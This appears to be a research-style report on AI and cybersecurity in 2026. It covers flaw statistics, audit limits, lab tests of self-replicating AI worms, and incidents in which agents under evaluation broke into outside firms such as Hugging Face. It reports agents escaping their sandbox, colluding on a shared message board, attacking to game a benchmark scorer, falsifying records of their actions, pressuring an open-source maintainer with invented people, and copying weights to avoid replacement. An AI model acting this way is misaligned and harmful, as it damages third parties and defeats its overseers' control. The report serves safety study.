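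ENISA (2026) is less useful for measuring how much attackers use AI. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists growing misuse of AI systems as a threat alongside ransomware, phishing, supply-chain attacks and denial-of-service attacks. By November, ENISA was warning that AI was "industrialising" cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw (Euronews, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency*, 2026).

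| Dataset | Period | Sample | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | Over 22,000 breaches from almost 100 contributors, plus public disclosures | Home users, failed attacks, most classified cases, unreported breaches |
| Mandiant | 2025 | Over 500,000 hours of investigations | Organisations that did not hire Mandiant |
| ENISA | Published September 2026 | Threats to the EU, with evidence that includes criminals' own leak sites | Attacks outside the EU, victims who kept quiet |
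| IBM | March 2025 to February 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | Organisations without a known breach |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 banned Claude accounts | Users of other models, users Anthropic did not catch |

Verizon describes its data as a convenience sample. The sample over-represents ransomware because ransomware gangs advertise their victims. It leaves out individuals, so it does not count people whose laptops or TV boxes are hijacked at home. The largest botnets consist mainly of such devices, so breach records and botnet counts cover largely separate sets of computers.

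The bigger problem is that a very stealthy intruder would not appear in these records, or in the outbreak record. The records also lag behind events. All the samples in the table except ENISA's, whose period is less clear, end by March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the AI break-ins of that summer.

### A hundred thousand flaws

Counts of software flaws are more up to date and have risen steeply. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws since the start of the year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, the security firm that produced the figures, attributes most of the increase to AI.

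A recorded flaw is a weakness that someone has reported, not a break-in. If defenders spent a year using AI to find every flaw in their products, the number of recorded flaws would be enormous, but everyone would be safer as long as the flaws were fixed.

According to VulnCheck, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Even at that share, the number of exploited flaws would double if the total doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The share may also rise later, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in November. A flaw counts as exploited whether it has one victim or a million, so the share is a poor measure of how many computers attackers have compromised.

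Rich software makers have been able to speed up repairs. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have had a harder time. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the backlog of reports led to the closure of reporting programmes at cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a vast range of products, and at HackerOne, a company that runs rewards for finding flaws.

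Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck reviewed it and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026. The fixed share, about 4%, probably understates the repairs, because some of the other flaws may be recent, trivial or already fixed without anyone updating the ledger. Even so, a great many of them would have to be such cases for the repair rate to look good.

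A published fix protects a system only once its owner installs it, and owners were falling behind even before the surge. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of software flaws that attackers have exploited, and Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

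The main cause seems to have been the growing number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to deal with, up from 11, and individual detections in one large dataset rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year. Organisations also fixed a record number of instances before the flaws were listed, about 64 million, up from 49 million. Verizon suspects that organisations are approaching a limit, because 60 to 70% of listed flaws have remained open after a week in every year it has studied.

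An owner who installs every fix on the day it appears would still be exposed to some of these attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attackers started exploiting a flaw, on average, a week before its fix came out. Attackers also keep using old flaws. Verizon's partners detected attacks almost every day on nearly half of the listed flaws they could monitor for attacks, and four-fifths of these frequently attacked flaws dated from before 2024.

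Slow repair keeps N in the worm equation, the number of machines that a given flaw exposes, high for longer. The surge therefore makes the world's computers easier to attack, at least until repair catches up, but it is not evidence that an attacker has got in.

### What an audit examines

Among the types of security audit, only a compromise assessment is a search for intruders. Investigators check activity logs, running programs and stored files for signs of a current or past intruder. Most security audits have other purposes. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares an organisation's protections with a written standard by reading policies, interviewing staff and checking a sample of settings. The auditor might find, for example, that a fifth of administrator accounts lack a second login step. In a penetration test, hired testers try to break in, within limits of time and scope agreed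 with the client, and report the routes that worked. In a government audit, auditors usually examine whether public bodies are managing the risk properly, and may use any of the other methods.

The UK's National Audit Office reported in *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) that independent assessors who examined 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps, including several basic protections at a low level of maturity. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack.

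The other audit was an outside check on 1,062 American drinking water systems, which serve about 193 million people. The inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency published the results in November 2024. The check found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of the systems, which serve about 26.6 million people, and less serious weaknesses at another 211.

Both audits looked for weaknesses, not intruders. The American figures mean that an attacker might have been able to get into 97 water systems, but they don't show whether anyone did. Even in a system that meets every item of the standard, someone using an administrator's stolen password could remain for months, and an auditor checking the settings would have no reason to notice.

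A direct test of global compromise would need surprisingly few machines. Suppose AI controls a share p of all computers, and an examination detects this with probability s on each machine where it is true. The chance that n randomly chosen machines all appear clean is then:

(1 − ps)^n

If AI controlled half of the world's computers and the examination were perfect, ten randomly chosen machines would all appear clean only about once in a thousand attempts. If the examination caught only one in ten compromised machines, a hundred machines would all appear clean about 0.6% of the time. Global compromise requires control of most systems in every layer, so a convincing clean sample from one layer would refute it.

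The sample is difficult to draw because nobody has a list of the world's computers to choose from, and the owners of power stations and military networks do not admit randomly chosen inspectors. Real audits cover the systems that a particular authority is responsible for and has reason to worry about. The British assessors looked at systems that the government considered critical, and the American inspectors looked at larger water suppliers. Their results cannot simply be scaled up to other countries or other kinds of machine. The formula also assumes that s is above zero. If an intruder could fool the examination every time, examining more machines would not help.

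Some new audits will examine the AI companies themselves. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps carry out voluntary commitments from September, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Little is public about what the auditors will examine. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may begin work before they have a standard to apply. The reference to internal controls suggests a compliance audit more than a search for intrusions. Such an audit could still produce useful evidence, for instance on whether a company would notice one of its own agents running where it should not, but it would cover only six companies' machines.

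## Can AI agents break into networks and copy themselves unaided?

In laboratory tests published between May and December 2026, AI agents broke into networks with no human help after launch, and some installed working copies of themselves on the machines they had taken over. However, no single model has done both well. The models best at breaking in run only in their makers' data centres, while those that have copied themselves are smaller, open-weight models, which the researchers gave easy targets.

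Copying itself is harder for an AI agent than for an ordinary worm. Slammer was one tiny program that could run as soon as it arrived. An AI agent needs a language model, which consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, learned in training. To copy itself, the agent has to break into another machine, get the weights onto it, set up the software that runs them, and start a new agent. It also needs a machine powerful enough to run the model, or access to one.

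### A worm with no fixed plan of attack

The most thorough test of whether an AI agent can spread across a network comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team based mainly at the University of Toronto. The team built a worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that can run on a single high-end GPU (the type of chip that data centres use for AI). They released it into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and connected devices such as a printer and a camera. Every machine had at least one planted flaw of a kind common in real companies, such as outdated software or a default password. The worm started with no information about the network's layout or flaws.

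The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20.4. Descendants of the first copy reached about five generations on average, and seven at most. The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws identified, so the machine counts are the better measure of its spread.

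Only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine worked. In most of the failures, the model chose the right approach but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this because other copies could try again where one had failed. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself successfully 88% of the time. The worm ran without people, but the model made so many mistakes when setting up copies that the researchers wrote ready-made tools to do most of that step.

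Past worms could not gain new ways of breaking in after release. Guan and colleagues tested whether an AI worm can. Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers gave the worm access to public information about these flaws, and it gained full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could therefore gain new targets whenever someone publishes a new flaw, which is a serious problem because organisations take a long time to install fixes. The researchers did not test whether the worm could discover zero-days itself, which would be harder.

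The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of the network. Slammer probably took a little over two minutes to reach half of its victims around the world. The number of infected machines also rose roughly in a straight line at first, whereas a classic worm's would have kept doubling. The set-up may explain this. In the main runs, every copy of the worm used a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network, so infecting more machines gave the worm no extra computing power. A worm that gained GPUs as it spread might speed up over time, but Guan and colleagues caution that a worm starting with only one GPU could be slower than theirs.

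Because of the shared pool, the main runs also did not show whether the worm could set up its model on stolen hardware. The researchers tested this separately on machines with real GPUs, giving the agent administrator access from the start. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), the agent got the model running and launched a copy that used it. Each part of the process worked separately, but the researchers did not test all the parts together.

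The worm had other artificial advantages. Every machine could reach every other machine, whereas many companies divide their networks into segments. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or system for detecting intruders. Guan and colleagues describe the layout as a worst case. Their result is good evidence that the worm could exploit a wide variety of flaws when it met them, but little evidence of what share of a real company's machines it would infect. The researchers also held back in some ways, using a fairly small model that was already about a year old and not trying to make the worm hard to detect or remove.

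The experiment partly undercuts the objection that an AI swarm would cost too much to run, because a worm that uses its victims' hardware costs its owner nothing extra for each new infection. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them large enough to run the model. But few ordinary offices own one. Most of these chips are presumably in large data centres, whose operators have good reason to watch for unauthorised use.

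News reports also use "AI worm" to mean a piece of text that gets an AI assistant to pass it on. Guan and colleagues give the example of RAGworm, a self-copying instruction that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed could spread between AI email assistants in forwarded messages. Text like this contains no model and does not need to break into a computer. It spreads only among assistants that obey it, so the companies behind them could stop it by changing how the assistants respond. In the Toronto experiment, the AI model was the attacker, and its targets did not need to use AI.

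### Copying a complete model

A month before the Toronto paper, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the part that the Toronto team's main runs left out. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and install a complete AI model there, and counted a run as a success if the installed model answered requests. The table shows the results for the first target. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number before the B in their names is their total parameters in billions.

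| Model | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
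| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The rates Air and colleagues report exclude runs in which the model refused. This is the better measure of ability, because a determined attacker could try again or use a version of an open-weight model that does not refuse. The rate across all runs is closer to what someone would get by simply asking, and for GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen model it is less than half the reported rate.

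The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen3.5-122B rather than copy themselves, because their makers keep the weights private. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could break into an easy target and install another developer's model. Only the Qwen results show self-replication in the ordinary sense.

Even so, the models have improved rapidly. The success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B did better than a previous-generation model more than four times its size.

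Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian machine. Each break-in exploited a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued. As far as the researchers know, nobody had previously shown an AI model breaking into a machine and copying itself there.

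This shows that a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. In a longer series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At those rates, a chain with one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. A real worm could make many attempts at each step, and it would keep growing as long as each copy produced, on average, more than one new copy before someone removed it. If between 6% and 33% of attempts succeed, a copy needs about 3 to 17 attempts on average to produce one more, which may not be many for a program nobody has noticed.

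Palisade's targets were even easier than Toronto's, since each had one simple flaw and no defences. In the four-machine chain, every target also had a suitable GPU, and each copy could find the next target by a name given in the prompt. A worm on the internet would have to search for machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough, and such machines are scarce.

A year earlier, researchers were mostly testing these skills separately. RepliBench, published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of its maker's systems, installing them elsewhere and staying there. The institute tested five leading models and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication,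 although they succeeded at many of the components. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 families, according to Air and colleagues.

Also in 2025, a team at Fudan University tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves without human help. These systems already had access to the copy's destination, so they did not have to break in. One 32-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time. The main advance in 2026 was combining copying with a break-in.

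### A slow worm on household devices

The Toronto and Palisade agents needed expensive chips, which limits where they could spread. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether smaller models could spread using cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested.

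That result concerns installation and does not show that the model could have broken into those devices or moved from one to the next. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Only larger models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could complete the whole process. They did so in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some of the security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

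Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small self-copying models might be possible soon after. As of early December 2026, there did not seem to be any public report of a small model passing Anthropic's tests. Whether the prediction counts as met also depends on the test. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion-parameter mark, completed a chain of break-ins and copies in Palisade's experiment in May. But it ran on data-centre chips and attacked prepared targets, so it is not clear that it could do the same with household devices.

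A worm of this kind might take days to double in number, Zhou and Freeman estimate. For illustration, suppose the doubling time is three days and nothing gets in the way. Getting from one copy to 10 million, roughly the size of the BadBox 2.0 botnet, takes log2(10,000,000), or about 23.3 doublings:

3 days × 23.3 ≈ 70 days

It would take a little over three weeks with a doubling time of one day, and more than five months with a doubling time of one week. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the doubling time of such a worm outside a laboratory. The calculation also leaves out the levelling-off in the spread formula.

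It leaves out removal too, which matters far more for a slow worm than for a fast one. Nobody could have cleaned up Slammer as fast as it spread, but if owners and internet providers cleaned up half of the infected devices every three days, a worm with a three-day doubling time would not grow at all. Quick removal is hard to rely on for household devices, though, because few people check their TV box for intruders and, as Zhou and Freeman point out, a worm like this would have no central point to shut off. It would also stay small for a long time. After a month of doubling every three days, there would be only about a thousand copies among billions of connected devices.

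### Breaking into a network with no planted route

The best evidence on break-ins comes from AISI's "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks for testing attackers. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

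The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find, and it followed many recommended security practices, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

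Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tried them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, without human help and by routes that the designers had not intentionally created. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in a row make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above 78%, although its rate on other networks might differ.

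The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior that the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The models had three advantages that a real intruder might not have. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks. Nobody was defending the network. An error in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. It is hard to know how much the extra access helped, but it was not enough for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same access and failed every time.

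Zero Energy did not test whether the models could copy themselves. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra run on computers that OpenAI controls, and the test gave them no chance to take their own weights. A worm needs a model that it can carry with it or find on a victim's machine, so the risk of spreading depends on how far open-weight models are behind. In July 2026, AISI put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Outside testers were assessing GPT-6 Astra in September, so if that gap held, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. However, AISI warned that the measured gap did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

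### Replies from the critics

#### Planted flaws

Critics can fairly say that an agent is bound to find a way in if researchers have put one there. For break-ins, the newer tests largely answer this. Zero Energy had no planted route, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has gone further by using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which a model has to find unknown flaws and use them to reach a specific goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of attempts at the challenges rated easy, 30% at medium ones and 39% at hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed between 14% and 17% in each group. Neither model solved any of the top-rated "elite" challenges. (The ratings are evidently a rough guide, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.)

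Guan and colleagues cite a study in which an agent system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine out of ten professional penetration testers on a live company network. ARTEMIS moved between machines but did not copy itself.

The objection still applies to self-copying, because the Toronto and Palisade experiments both relied on planted flaws. The flaws were realistic enough, since many of Toronto's came from CISA's list of exploited flaws, which organisations often leave unfixed. But a network with an exploitable flaw on every machine is unrealistic.

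#### Absent defenders

No published test adequately addresses this objection. AISI acknowledged in July that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, but still no defenders. Irregular's shorter tests cover evasion among other subjects, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks in that set at least once. But evading one security tool in a self-contained exercise is much easier than staying hidden from a team of people looking for an intruder.

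Defenders would probably make the most difference against the worms. The Toronto worm took five days to reach half of a small network, which would give a competent security team time to notice it and disconnect machines. An attack on the scale of Zero Energy, however, could be over in one night.

#### Explicit instructions

In all of these experiments, researchers told the agents to attack or set them up to do so. The results are therefore evidence of what agents can do, not of what they would choose to do, as Air and colleagues also point out. This distinction matters a great deal when judging the risk that AI will spread on its own initiative, but not the risk that a criminal will tell it to attack.

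Some older experiments did test whether models were inclined to copy themselves. Air and colleagues mention one from 2025 in which more than half of the models tested tried to do so when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. In another, from 2024, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers designed these situations to see whether the behaviour could occur at all, so the results are a poor guide to how often it would occur in normal use.

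#### Conspicuous activity

After the Palisade study came out, security experts told Live Science that modern models are too big to move around unnoticed (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One expert said it was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Mythos to copy itself, because of the resources it would need. He thought a more realistic worry in the near term was criminals using AI agents to speed up their existing operations.

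The point about size is right for the largest models, and none of the experiments described here contradicts it, but it is much weaker for small ones. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 122-billion-parameter model takes up 244 gigabytes and a 9-billion-parameter model takes up 18. Over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, the larger model would take about 27 hours to send and the smaller one about two. Compression can shrink both. But small models are worse at breaking into networks. The Toronto worm also left plenty of traces, though its makers deliberately did not teach it to hide.

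#### Alleged alarmism

Some critics suspect the warnings are marketing. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an article about the Palisade study, called Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview a "masterful display of AI fearmongering-as-hype". AI companies do benefit when their products sound powerful. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so a warning about small open-weight models may help its business.

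Most of the evidence, though, comes from universities, a nonprofit and a government institute, and does not depend on Anthropic. Palisade exists to draw attention to AI risks, which is a reason to look closely at how it designed its tests. But it has published its code and records of its runs, so sceptics can check them. AISI seems to have been surprised by how capable the newest models were. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

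The charge of alarmism is stronger against the coverage of Anthropic's October study. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) told readers that such worms could soon infest their smart home devices. The small models that would fit on those devices had not yet completed the whole process, even in tests that left out some security measures.

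## Have AI agents broken into real systems without being asked?

Yes, in 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack, and agents at AISI tried to. Most of these agents had been told to attack a practice target in a hacking test, but the break-ins still count as unauthorised because the agents went beyond that target.

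### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began inside OpenAI and ended at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Outsiders have checked only part of it, and OpenAI had an interest in presenting itself well, but the report includes much that reflects badly on the company.

The first signs came in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files from the internet but could not get online. It tried and failed to connect through an internal service that supplied agents with approved software packages. On 12 May another agent that also needed a file left a note on the service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had used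 the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this at about that time.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package service. They were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The activity continued until it crashed the service late on 4 July.

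OpenAI's responders only then found that agents had administrator access. They took the service offline on 5 July, brought up a fresh copy the next day and closed the flaw that had let the agents in. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see why the message board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new board.

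On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents extracted data from the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrator-level access to several clusters, groups of machines that a company manages together. The agents were still copying source code early on 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut them out.

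Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Its AI-assisted monitoring had been the first to detect the attack. The company had told law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible. It had also improved its alerting so that a severe warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

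OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the package service, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July they linked the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

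OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into another company. It began investigating after an alert about new activity on its own systems, so it might have taken much longer if the agents had stopped on 13 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the monitoring it had at the time raised an alert two weeks before the breach, and people decided to carry on.

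### What the agents reached and how OpenAI removed them

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production "workers", the program instances that process datasets for the live service. Several workers can share one physical machine, so the 41 may have been running on fewer computers. The agents gained full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. OpenAI describes some of the agents' administrator-level access as read-only. The agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached the live service. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

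The agents gained at least as much access at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in a later round of tests gained administrator control of the cluster that hosted the package service. They read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Some of these agents came from a different model than the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They regained administrator access to the package service with material that earlier agents had left in its storage. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

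Access to other services was more limited. Agents stored files in one person's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and they took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had compromised either provider's own systems.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also wiped the machines they knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job involving the family of research models behind the attack, but they later found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was running this version itself, so it was not an escaped copy, but the discovery shows that even a model's owner can lose track of where it is in use. OpenAI locked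 the models' weights in restricted storage.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so probably no more than 6% of them used the board. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran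 on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents divided the work among themselves. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of those assignments. The agents developed signals for claiming or vetoing a job, but their coordination sometimes failed and they came into conflict.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would check their work on ExploitGym. Many of the benchmark's tasks appear to be impossible. Its creators put the share at 30 to 40%, while OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they had read the benchmark's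 paper and believed that the scorer would check how they got each answer.

OpenAI was not running any such check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks without carrying out the attack.

OpenAI puts more emphasis than METR on agents looking for solutions to copy. METR accepts that some did this, but notes that many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. Under both explanations, the agents were cheating on a test. METR also found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents falsified records of their own actions, which makes such behaviour harder to detect later.

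The attack was much weaker by the time Hugging Face ended it. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at once, and all eleven of the main coordinators that METR identified were gone by early that day. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face therefore expelled only the agents that remained, and its success is weak evidence of how it would have coped with 700 agents that kept going.

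The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, which covered most of the agents' activity. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators could not run the main research model themselves.

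OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the early signs in May, the deeper break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

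Even so, the investigators had access to the agents' unedited reasoning, and OpenAI twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. The findings about numbers, motive and teamwork deserve a fair amount of confidence, but OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened before 7 July and after 13 July.

### The other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents within two days. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic reported searching about 481 million transcripts and finding nothing else as severe.

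All four incidents took place in hacking tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt by the agent to hide its actions.

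AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had set up.

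Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta's test was also connected to the internet by accident. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta's model had broken into another company, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

| Incident | What agents reached | Told it was a simulation? | Who noticed, and when | Known harm |
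|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July | Hugging Face, OpenAI, accounts on other services | Unclear; told to use only one specified flaw | Hugging Face, within about two days; OpenAI made the link after nine | Agents copied private data, code and credentials |
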